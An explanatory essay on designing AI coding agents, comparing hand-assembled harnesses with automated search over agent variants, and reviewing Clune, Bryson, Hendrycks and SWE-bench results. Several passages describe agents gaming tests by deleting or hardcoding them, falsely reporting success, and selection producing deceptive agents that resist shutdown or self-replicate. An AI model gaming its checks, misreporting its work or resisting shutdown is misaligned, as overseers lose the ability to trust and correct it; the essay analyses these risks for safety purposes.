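# Building capable AI agents: adding components to one model or selecting among many simple agents

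## Assembled agents and selected agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and choosing the next action. In current agents, a language model (a network trained to continue text) chooses the actions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as one that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

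A model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to carry out the commands it writes. That software is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop.

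Engineers can get a more capable agent out of a given model in two broad ways. They can assemble one, adding components to the harness because they expect each to help, or they can set up a search that produces many variants, tests them and keeps those that score well. Jeff Clune has drawn a similar contrast between two paths to general AI.

### One bug and one loop

Suppose a user reports that a date library rejects 29 February in leap years. The research agent mini-SWE-agent, from Princeton and Stanford, would work on the bug using only the bash command line. Its core is about 100 lines of Python.

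Its harness starts a list with two messages, the general instructions and the bug report. It then checks that the run is within its limits on steps and cost, sends the whole list to the model and appends the reply. The reply contains a shell command, perhaps a text search for the word "leap". The harness runs the command, appends the output and repeats the process. Over the next few turns, the model might print the relevant file, write a short script that reproduces the fault, change one comparison and run the tests. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished. Each command runs in its own process, so only the files and the text in the list carry over between steps.

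In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four necessary conditions and argues for each by describing what goes wrong without it. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot access the library. If nothing manages the context (the text the model receives at each step), old output crowds out useful information. Without at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it claims. On a strict reading, mini-SWE-agent fails the context condition because it appends everything and discards nothing. Barbaste and colleagues instead treat its ever-growing list as the smallest form of context management, so the definitions disagree about the simplest harnesses.

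The bare loop is nevertheless a strong agent. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, checked by human reviewers, in which an agent must produce a code change that passes unit tests. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, at a cost of $1.29 per task. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated. Adding components can therefore barely raise scores on this set, so the case for them has to rest on longer tasks, lower cost or greater safety.

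### Adding memory, retrieval and a router

When mini-SWE-agent finishes the leap-year bug, it discards its list of messages. It starts the next bug in the same library from scratch, even if it spent ten steps discovering that the tests only pass with the clock set to UTC. With a memory store, the agent writes this fact down and can use it in later runs.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives notation that makes the change precise. An agent at time *t* is *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ*ₜ is the model's parameters and *Σ*ₜ is the scaffold. The scaffold is (*p*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *𝒯*ₜ, *g*ₜ), consisting of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *X*ₜ is the temporary state of a run, which the system normally discards at the end. The message list is part of *X*ₜ, while a saved note about UTC is part of *m*ₜ and therefore of the agent itself. Saved notes make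 the agent harder to understand, because two runs with the same model and the same bug can now differ depending on what earlier runs wrote down. A note can also become outdated when somebody rewrites the test suite.

An agent with memory still needs a way to tell which notes matter now, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out. The harness can show the model all of its notes if there are ten, but with ten thousand it needs a retriever, a component that selects a few to fit the task. Agents also need to retrieve source code. In the bare loop, the model does this itself by issuing search commands, and production systems still work in a fairly similar way. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied retrieves code with vector embeddings, which are numerical representations that let software match passages by meaning. The harnesses use text search,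 file-name patterns and parsers instead. When an agent with both a store and a retriever is missing a fact, either the note was never stored or the retriever didn't select it.

A router decides which model, tool or sub-agent handles a task or step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes rules for assigning subtasks to models in its list of the ordinary parts of a harness. The simplest possible router is probably the one the SWE-bench project (2025) tried in mini-SWE-agent, a one-line change that sent each step at random to either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. The mixture solved 39 of 50 issues, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone and 33 for Sonnet 4 alone, and its cost was between theirs.

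Fifty issues is a small sample, as the developers acknowledge. Strict alternation between the same two models solved 333 issues, or 66.6%, again more than either model separately. But GPT-5 mixed with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 50, between the 32 and 29 that those models solved separately. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the pair of models, and when the switching is random, it cannot come from choosing the right model for each step. Routers in products do try to choose the right model, and the one in Google's Gemini CLI uses classifiers, among other rules, to send each request to the cheapest Gemini model that should be able to handle it.

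### Letting a search choose

The other strategy can start with the same 100 lines of Python as its seed. A program, often a language model, makes altered copies of the seed. One copy might add an instruction to reproduce every fault before editing any code, and another might cut long command output to its last 200 lines. The search tests the copies on a set of bugs, keeps one or more of the best scorers and drops the rest. It then picks one of the variants it has kept as the next parent and repeats the process.

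Ren and colleagues express the general form of such an update, with the model held fixed, as

*Σ*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*Σ*₁:ₜ, *E*).

*E* is the evidence from running the current agent, and *U* is the rule that turns this evidence and the earlier scaffolds into the next scaffold. In a selective search, *U* keeps a change because of its test score, so nobody has to know why the change helped. If the search runs long enough, it may produce a division of labour that no designer specified, which is what "emergent structure" means. Selecting by score also makes credit assignment difficult. When a child with three changes beats its parent, we can't tell from the score which change caused the improvement, or whether one of them did harm.

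A finished agent from either process might contain a memory, a retriever and a router, but the reason each part is there depends on the process.

The results of a search depend on how its candidates are tested. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could generate and modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules, so much of the selection was manual. An automatic test removes the need for that user but introduces the risk of score gaming, which means raising the measured score without doing the task it was meant to measure. A variant could delete the failing leap-year test, or write code that returns the right answer only for the date in that test. Selection then copies the trick into the next generation. De Macedo describes a related failure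 in which an agent meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. A search that scored agents by their own reports would favour this behaviour, which is one reason to score them with tests they cannot edit.

### Who decides the structure, and how many agents act

Discussions of agent design often conflate two questions: whether a person or a search decides the structure, and how many agents act when the finished system runs. Both people and searches have produced single agents and teams. For example, a search may test hundreds of variants and deliver a single agent, while a designer can specify a team of five without testing any alternative.

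mini-SWE-agent has a structure that people chose and one agent that acts. Anthropic's research system is also the work of human designers, but a lead agent there hands parts of a question to several sub-agents that work in parallel. Barbaste and colleagues relay Anthropic's report that this arrangement beat a single-agent baseline by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat.

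Agentic Harness Engineering, by Lin and colleagues, uses search to produce one main agent. It started with a harness that offered only bash, then automatically revised the tools, memory and other parts. Barbaste and colleagues report that the result solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The search could also edit the settings for sub-agents, so the boundary between one agent and many is not entirely sharp. The Hayek machine, from 2000, combines search with many acting agents. Its small programs trade in an artificial economy, and those that lose their money disappear.

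Whether using several agents helps and whether a search would design a better team than engineers are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't answer the other. Anthropic's result addresses only the first question, for research tasks.

### Making control, interpretability and complexity checkable

Controllability is how reliably a designer can require, change or forbid a chosen behaviour without disturbing others. For example, to test the rule "never edit the test files", a designer can run the agent on 100 bugs before and after imposing the rule, repeating each run several times because a model's output varies. The designer then counts how many runs break the rule and how many bugs the agent no longer fixes. The results may depend heavily on whether the rule is in the prompt or in code. De Macedo calls a polite instruction to the model the weakest of controls. Code that makes the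 test directory read-only should work much better, but merely disabling an "edit file" tool may not, since an agent with a shell can change files in many other ways.

Interpretability is how well a person can say which part of a system produced a behaviour, and why. It can also be tested. A person reads the record of a run, names the part responsible and predicts what will happen without it. A tester then removes the part and runs the agent again. The share of correct predictions is a rough measure. mini-SWE-agent makes the record easy to read because, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, it is identical to the list of messages that the model receives. A reader can therefore see everything the model saw, but not why the network picked one command over another.

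Testing components by removing them one at a time makes two useful components look useless if each can substitute for the other. For example, if an agent loses its code retriever but still has a shell, the model may search the files itself. The score then stays the same, even though the agent had been relying on the retriever.

Complexity is the number of parts and interactions in the finished system. The resources used to find and run the system are measured separately, since a search that uses many resources can produce a simple agent. Lines of code are a poor substitute for a count of parts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million lines, but large portions of such programs have little to do with how the agent solves a task. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that three-fifths of the code in another agent, OpenCode, belongs to its user interfaces and developer kit. The random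 router, by contrast, adds a second model by changing only one line. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that a more useful quantity would be the complexity of the simplest harness that reaches a target success rate on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed model, but they have not measured it.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose an engineer has ten optional components, each of which can be present or absent. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. There are also 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of components that may interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. With *s* for the success rate, the interaction between components *i* and *j* on top of the bare loop is

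*s*(both) − *s*(*i* alone) − *s*(*j* alone) + *s*(neither).

Suppose the bare loop solves 60% of a set of tasks. Adding a store of ten thousand notes without a retriever leaves the rate at 60%, and so does adding a retriever without notes. Adding both raises it to 68%. The interaction is 68 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 8 percentage points, which is the entire gain. An engineer who adds components one at a time and keeps only those that help will reject both, as will a search that makes one change at a time and keeps only immediate improvements. An engineer who understands what a retriever is for will add the pair together, and can also skip the 256 configurations that have a retriever and no memory. A search can find the pair if it sometimes makes two changes at once or keeps variants that have not yet improved the rate.

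Measuring all 45 interactions this way takes 56 configurations: the bare loop, ten with a single component and 45 with two. That is more testing than many projects do, and it doesn't cover the 120 possible groups of three. A team that adds ten components one after another tests only ten configurations beyond the bare loop. A search of ten generations with two children each tests only 20 variants, just under 2% of the 1,024 possible configurations.

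A well-funded laboratory could test every combination of ten components if each were simply included or left out. Running all 1,024 configurations on 500 tasks would cost about $660,000 with Claude Opus 5, at the $1.29 a task that Vals AI recorded, and about $20,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 93.0% at $0.04 a task. But real components can also vary in design. If each could be absent or take one of three designs, there would be 4¹⁰ configurations, more than a million, and a search that rewrites code has no fixed list of options.

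Small samples make matters worse. If each of the 20 variants would solve half of all tasks in the long run, and each is tested on 50 tasks, the best will typically score around 63% by luck alone (treating their results as independent). The remedy is to test the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in designing or selecting it. Its score on those should fall back to about 50%. Hand-built agents need the same check, because engineers who tune a harness against a benchmark are selecting too. Barbaste and colleagues advise anyone who wants to retrieve code by meaning to show first, on held-out tasks, that this beats plain text search and parsing.

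A fair comparison must also give each method the same budget of attempts, computation and feedback. For example, Vals AI found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop, and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's much larger harness. But mini-SWE-agent cost $1.92 a task and Claude Code $0.67, so the results don't show which harness would do better for the same money. The problem grows when one of the methods is a search. Testing 20 variants on 50 tasks takes 1,000 attempts, each marked pass or fail. A hand-built agent that had one try at each task has received far less computation and feedback. To match the search, its designers would need 1,000 marked attempts of their own before both agents were tested on the held-out tasks.

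## Clune's case for search and Bryson's case for engineered modules

Comparing two methods at a matched budget shows which built the better agent at that budget. To predict which will do better in the long run, researchers have turned to more general arguments. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) argues for search, while Joanna Bryson's *Where Should Complexity Go?*, a chapter from the early 2000s, argues for carefully engineered modules. Clune was writing about general AI, roughly AI at least as smart as humans, and Bryson about the design of robots, simulated animals and other agents with many parts. Neither was writing about coding agents.

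### The manual path and the AI-generating algorithm

Clune calls the usual approach to general AI the manual path and divides it into two phases. First, researchers discover the building blocks that intelligence might require, such as memory, attention and planning. Then someone combines the blocks into one extremely complex machine. His table of possible blocks has nearly sixty entries, and he calls it very partial. He observes that most machine-learning papers introduce or refine a single block, and that researchers rarely mention the work of combining them.

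Clune expects combining the building blocks to be extraordinarily hard, for three reasons. The blocks can fit together in many different ways. They also interact, so one version of a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. Finally, engineers would have to debug a system with dozens or hundreds of parts, many of them black boxes, without knowing which part to adjust. The successful efforts that Clune cites combined about six to thirteen blocks, and even in those, each block's contribution could not be established. A hundred blocks would form 4,950 pairs that might interact. Clune also sees a social obstacle, because science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while combining the blocks might need something like the Apollo programme.

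Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much as possible automatically. It has three "pillars". The first is searching over network architectures instead of designing them by hand. The second is meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a learner on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. The third, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied, is generating training environments automatically. He and his colleagues had taken a first step with POET, a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated robots. When the robot training on a course handles it well, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course and tests the existing robots on it. If the new course is neither too easy nor too hard, POET keeps it and trains a copy of the best-performing robot on it. When a robot gets stuck on its own course, a robot trained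 on a different course can replace it and often does much better.

Clune wants to generate environments because he doubts that a search can reach an ambitious goal by maximising a score for it. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by keeping those that do best on IQ tests, because they would all fail. A score can also mislead, as engineers who rewarded devices for heating food a little faster would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Similarly, a search may reject a memory store because the agent doesn't yet have a retriever. Clune favours quality diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate in each niche, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one, and let a candidate from one niche take over another.

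Clune expects the designers of an AI-GA to supply some ingredients, such as the types of neuron. He also denies that it is an "evolutionary approach", because the outer process could adjust one system in small steps instead of selecting from a population. Clune later worked on a population of coding agents that modify themselves, but in 2019 he argued for automating design in general.

### Does learning always replace hand design?

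Clune argues from history that hand-designed solutions tend to give way to learned ones. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system. They then designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation to learn the features as well, and the results were better and more general. Clune saw the same shift starting in network design, where automatic searches had found record-setting architectures for CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks.

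Clune cites *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) in support, as it draws a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, he writes, but later holds it back. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world.

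Sutton's examples support only part of Clune's case. A chess program searches through possible moves while it plays, whereas an AI-GA searches through possible designs, so the chess result is weak evidence on whether a search should design the program. Speech and vision are closer to Clune's claim, but people still decided a good deal in advance. Sutton notes that convolution (applying the same small filter across an image) and certain invariances are built into modern vision networks.

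A language-model agent combines a learned model with a hand-written harness, so it resembles the middle stage in the history of computer vision. How far the trend argument applies to such an agent depends on what each hand-written part does.

Some parts control what information reaches the model. A rule that cuts command output to 200 lines may discard a line the model needed, just as a hand-designed edge detector can discard useful detail from an image. Learning could plausibly replace such parts. mini-SWE-agent's high score fits this view, because its model chooses what to search for and read. Code retrieval fits less well, because developers of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied preferred simple hand-written tools, operated by a strong model, to learned embeddings.

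Other parts carry out actions or restrict them. Some program has to execute the model's shell commands, however good the model is. A designer who wants the test directory to be read-only gains nothing by replacing a file permission with a learned judgement that is right 99% of the time. The history of computer vision has no close counterpart to these parts, so it gives little reason to expect learning to replace them.

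Even where the trend argument applies, it supports learning over hand design but not a search over harnesses. A company could make a planner unnecessary by training a better model, without a population of agents. Language models fit neither of Clune's paths neatly. People designed their architecture and training procedure, as on the manual path, but the models became capable with a fairly small set of building blocks and a great deal of computation. Clune allowed for something like this when he wrote that the manual path might need only a few blocks, though he would have counted that as support for AI-GAs.

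Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and Clune expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. An engineer who has to deliver an agent this year could agree with both and still write its planner by hand.

### What evolution shows about cost

Clune's other main argument is that his approach is the only one we can be certain will work, because it already has. Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, started from the simplest replicators and produced the human mind.

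This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't help anyone set a budget. Evolution shows only that such a process needs no more computation to produce general intelligence than life on Earth used, an amount Clune calls unfathomable. That upper bound is many orders of magnitude above a laboratory's budget, so it can't show whether the budget is enough. A single success also doesn't show how likely success was, because anyone who asks lives on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, and would see that success even if a billion similar planets had produced only microbes.

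Clune predicts that researchers will find abstractions of evolution that cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but concedes that the manual path uses computation more efficiently. He thinks the AI-GA path is more likely to produce general AI first, though he is highly uncertain, and says he would be much more confident if vastly more computation became available tomorrow. He would want more investment in AI-GAs even if they had only a 1% to 5% chance of producing it first.

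Searches over agents are affordable for a different reason. They start with a trained model and a working loop, and may need to find only a modest improvement. Clune considers searching for a specific target practical in this situation, when the learner is not far from the desired skill. At the prices Vals AI recorded, testing 20 variants on 50 tasks would cost about $1,290 with Claude Opus 5 or $40 with GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding the cost of writing the variants. Evidence that such searches are worthwhile has to come from running them, and the example of evolution adds very little.

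### Bryson's rule: constant coordination belongs inside one agent

Clune also concedes that an AI-GA would probably produce a complex machine whose workings nobody understands, although he had studied how selection can produce modular networks. He wants work on the manual path to continue even if AI-GAs win, because people learn how intelligence works by taking it apart and rebuilding it piece by piece.

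Bryson approaches complexity as an engineer who has to design and debug the system. She asks which parts should be separate agents and which should be modules inside one agent. She argues that communication between agents should be the simplest part of the system, and that modules that need extensive real-time coordination belong inside a single agent. Its designers can then use ordinary software engineering and a central mechanism for choosing actions.

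Bryson starts from the observation that animals behave in very complicated ways but communicate mostly through simple signals. She suggests four possible explanations. An animal can attend to only a few things at once. It could not direct another animal's movements in detail without a constant two-way exchange of information. Perception is unreliable, so signals have to be distinct. And members of a species share so much behaviour that a simple signal is often enough to trigger the right response. Under the test she draws from these explanations, a module should be an agent when such constraints hold and communication takes substantial resources. If one part can feed another exactly the data it needs, a function call or a data pipe will do.

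Bryson is sceptical of schemes in which the modules of one agent vote, negotiate or bid for control. Such a scheme has to reach a decision before the action is due, and it is only worthwhile if it takes less work to build than a list of priorities. She doubts that it usually does, because modules with different jobs have to describe themselves in terms all the others can use, which takes about as much effort as ranking the modules by hand. Even the legs of a six-legged robot, which operate identically, have to move at different times.

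Bryson simulated 16 primate-like agents in a walled enclosure, each with a drive to groom others for 14% of its time and a conflicting drive to wander alone. In the first condition, the agents knew only each other's locations. In the second, a groomer signalled to its partner during grooming, and the partner then held still. In the third, the groomer sent this signal while it was still approaching. Each condition ran for 11,000 changes of behaviour. Compared with the second condition, the earlier signal did not significantly shorten the approach and left the agents less time for grooming, so more communication brought no benefit. But all three conditions used separate modular agents with simple signals, so the simulation did not compare Bryson's design with one whose modules negotiate.

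Bryson's test nevertheless gives sensible results for current agents. A memory store and a retriever have to work together whenever the agent looks something up, and a function call handles this with little overhead, so they belong in one harness. The sub-agents in Anthropic's research system investigate separate parts of a question and need little coordination while they work, so they can be separate agents. Five agents editing the same file would have to keep telling each other what they had changed, in messages that take time to write and may leave something out. Bryson also makes exceptions, such as agents on physically separate machines and hybrids in which agents temporarily merge, and she says her generalisations need more formal study.

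Language models weaken Bryson's claim that ordinary software engineering can keep a modular agent manageable. Engineers can still debug a retriever by checking that a given query returns the expected note, but they can only estimate from repeated runs whether the model uses the note well. This is Clune's black-box module problem, and it arises even when the harness code is clean.

Bryson and Clune contradict each other less than they seem to, because her test concerns how many agents should act and his argument concerns who or what should design them. A designer could use Bryson's approach to limit a search, for example by fixing the interface between the retriever and the rest of the harness and letting the search rewrite only the retriever's code.

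### Would selected agents inherit the drives of animals?

In his safety section, Clune calls AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual path. The research aims to create a runaway process, and the right ingredients might come together suddenly, before researchers knew they had found them. Designers would have less control, so the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values. If they imitated the competition in nature, they might get violent and deceptive agents because those traits help an agent survive in the simulated world. Clune also asks whether it would be ethical to run a search in which simulated creatures might suffer. He is less sure it matters that the resulting AI would be harder to understand, since ordinary neural networks are already so opaque. He published anyway, partly because he expects society to pursue the fastest path and thinks it should know the risks.

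*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends this kind of worry to the whole AI industry. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Dan Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three because developers build many different systems, adapt old ones into new ones and imitate those that succeed. He adds that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outcompete one that must never break the law, because it has more options.

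Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. When copies have exactly the same trait as their originals, the equation reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a variant leaves and a bar marks an average. Suppose half the variants in a search cheat on their tests (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). If cheats leave 1.2 copies on average and honest variants 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the share of cheats rises from 50% to 60%. If a stricter test reverses those numbers, the share falls to 40%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they cannot tell us which trait will spread. That depends on what the selection rewards.

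In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply on this gap. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. They expect selfishness from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides what survives. They think AI systems are closer to domesticated animals because people control their reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

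Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that competition leaves people so little freedom in what they select that their choices amount to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, as customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are opaque. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

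The reply is effective against the idea that selection alone gives agents an animal's drive to survive. In an ordinary search over coding agents, a variant multiplies only when the search program copies it, and it gains nothing by resisting deletion. But control over reproduction is a weaker safeguard than the comparison with dogs suggests. A breeder can watch how a dog behaves, whereas an automated search may use only a score, so a variant that cheats on the test gets copied more. Boudry and Friederich treat deception mainly as something an already selfish agent might do to survive selection, an argument they consider close to circular. But a variant can cheat on a test without any such motive. *What Does AI Want?*, a follow-up essay by Boudry, argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on success. Even if that is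 true of deployed models, it doesn't apply to variants in a search, because their propagation depends on their scores.

A researcher can also recreate natural competition within a controlled search, by starting and stopping a simulated struggle for survival but letting survival determine which agents reproduce. Clune warns about this case, and Boudry and Friederich agree that a truly Darwinian tournament over many generations could produce agents that seek dominance and resist shutdown. They have the same concern about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision.

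In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry maintains today's systems are still fully domesticated, but endorses the paper's proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents. A search over coding agents fits the breeder description only as long as the agents cannot edit the code that scores them or launch copies of themselves.

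## Coding agents with few components and with many

Coding agents range in size from mini-SWE-agent, with a 100-line core, to Codex, with a million lines. They show what engineers add to a model when they design the structure themselves. Barbaste and colleagues read the code of eleven coding agents, mostly in versions from July 2026. Four come from companies that train models: Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Mistral Vibe (Mistral). The other seven are open-source projects: mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Aider, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw, a general assistant that hands coding work to other agents. Anthropic has not published Claude Code's source, so they used a snapshot that circulated in March.

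The study divides every harness into the same seven subsystems, though some designers deliberately leave one out.

| Subsystem | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of events, with several actions running at once |
| Connection to models | mini-SWE-agent: one prompt template and one call | Hermes: five hand-written connections and 29 provider profiles |
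| Tools | mini-SWE-agent: bash only | Claude Code: 43 tools with defined input formats |
| Memory and context | mini-SWE-agent: a message list that only grows | Codex: a background agent that maintains notes across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews risky actions and an operating-system sandbox |
| Orchestration of several agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents |
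| Extensions | mini-SWE-agent: replaceable Python classes | Pi: a small core to which users add nearly everything else |

mini-SWE-agent supplies the smallest form in six of the seven rows, but the largest forms come from several products. A harness can be elaborate in one subsystem and bare in another. Pi, for example, accepts extensions of almost every kind but gives the model only four tools by default.

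Claude Code would fix the leap-year bug with the same basic loop as mini-SWE-agent, but with many more components around it. It loads any CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for the project, and gives the model separate tools for searching, reading and editing. If the model requests four files at once, the harness reads them in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time. To change the faulty comparison, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the edit fails unless the old text occurs exactly once in the file. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness has the model summarize it and continues from the summary.

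Engineers also remove components. OpenHands has gone from ten methods for condensing a long history to three. Barbaste and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the specialised methods were unnecessary. Over the same months, mini-SWE-agent gained a time limit and a cap on consecutive malformed replies.

### Home-made loops and plain text search

General agent frameworks, such as the libraries LangChain and AutoGen, supply many of these parts ready-made, including loops, tool registries and memory. Barbaste and colleagues checked the dependency lists of all eleven systems and searched about four million lines of code for more than a dozen such frameworks. None of the agents runs on one, and Gemini CLI doesn't even use Google's own. The closest case is OpenCode, which uses an outside library to communicate with models but organises the agent's work itself. Otherwise, developers wrote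 their loops with the standard features of their programming language and kept their prompts as plain text or simple templates.

One likely reason is debugging. Anthropic's engineers warned in 2024 that frameworks can hide the prompts and responses a developer needs to see. The source code cannot show whether debugging was the developers' motive, and a company may also want control over the core of its product. The distinction is fading because Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their harnesses as libraries.

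The second missing component is retrieval by embeddings, which would match passages of code by meaning instead of by exact text. If the date library calls its leap-year function `is_bissextile`, a text search for "leap" would miss it, while an embedding search might find it. But a model in a loop can partly make up for this by searching again for "February" or "366", or by listing the file names and opening a promising one.

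Most of the harnesses find code with ripgrep, a fast text-search program, or a similar tool, along with file-name patterns. Several add information about the structure of the code. Aider uses a parser to extract the names of functions and classes, ranks them by relevance to the conversation and gives the model a map that fits within a token limit, 1,024 by default. OpenCode runs language servers, the programs that code editors use to detect errors, and reports their findings to the model after each edit. Many harnesses also load project instructions from Markdown files, in some cases only when the agent opens a file in the folder the instructions cover.

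Barbaste and colleagues give three reasons for preferring these methods. Code has explicit structure that a measure of similarity ignores, it changes so often that an index of embeddings quickly becomes outdated, and programmers' computers already have good search tools. They conclude that embeddings add overhead without much benefit on typical coding tasks. These reasons are plausible, but the study only examined what developers had built and did not test the alternatives. In CodeRAG-Bench, an earlier benchmark that they cite, retrieval helped substantially when a task required looking up documentation or using a library, but little or not at all when the model already had the information it needed. Embeddings might therefore still help with an unfamiliar library. OpenClaw uses them by default, but only to search past conversations.

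### What the scores can and cannot show

An earlier edition of the study listed SWE-bench Verified scores ranging from 69.1% for Codex to 77.6% for OpenHands, with mini-SWE-agent above 74%. Barbaste and colleagues removed the scores from the comparison because developers had reported their own results, using different models and settings. A ranking would therefore have compared the models as much as the harnesses.

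*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), lists a closer match in which both harnesses use Claude Opus 4.5. Mini-SWE-agent scores 76.8% and OpenHands 77.6%, a gap of four of the 500 issues. These figures are source-reported and don't come from one controlled test, so other settings may differ. OpenHands has roughly 80,000 to 110,000 lines of code, and mini-SWE-agent has about 5,000, including everything outside its core. If the figures are even roughly right, the extra code did very little for the success rate on this benchmark.

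The benchmark has serious defects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the news site The Decoder, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit covered 138 issues that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require an exact error message that isn't in the bug report. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

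About 82 issues, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent and failed only 15 issues, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. A faulty test rejects some correct solutions and accepts others, so some of the model's solutions may have matched what the tests demanded. In other cases the model may have remembered the published fix. The score alone does not show which explanation applies to which issues.

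Leaked problems probably also hide differences between harnesses. A model that can reproduce the fix to the leap-year bug from its training data hardly needs a good search tool, a memory store or a way to recover from mistakes. The near-tie between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands is therefore weak evidence that the differences in their components would matter as little on a new problem.

### Different harnesses with the same model

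Harnesses made a larger difference in *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the results of five leading open-source agents on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a different subset of the benchmark. All five agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best agent solved 147 issues and the others between 102 and 119. Of the 300 issues, 184 were solved by at least one agent, but only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that a hand-designed harness limits what the model can do, since the best agent missed 37 issues that the same model had solved in another harness.

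Much of this pattern could arise by chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose a single agent, run five times on the 300 issues, always solves 50 of them, solves 140 half the time, and never solves the rest. Each run would solve about 120 issues. About 54 would be solved in all five runs, and about 186 in at least one. These totals are close to the real ones, so the 37 missed issues are not evidence that a better harness would have solved them. But chance is a poor explanation for the best agent's lead. The hypothetical agent's runs would rarely differ from their average of 120 by more than a dozen issues, and the best agent solved 147. At least one harness therefore seems to have made GPT-4o considerably more effective than the rest did.

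*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that larger harnesses did no better than a small one on research work. Its benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks, which researchers wrote by hand to cover work that people find easy and agents often get wrong. The tasks include reviewing a manuscript and remembering which proposals a supervisor has already rejected. With Claude Opus 4.7, the small harness, mini-SWE-agent, succeeded on 68.3% of tasks, compared with 64.6% for Hermes and 62.2% for Claude Code.

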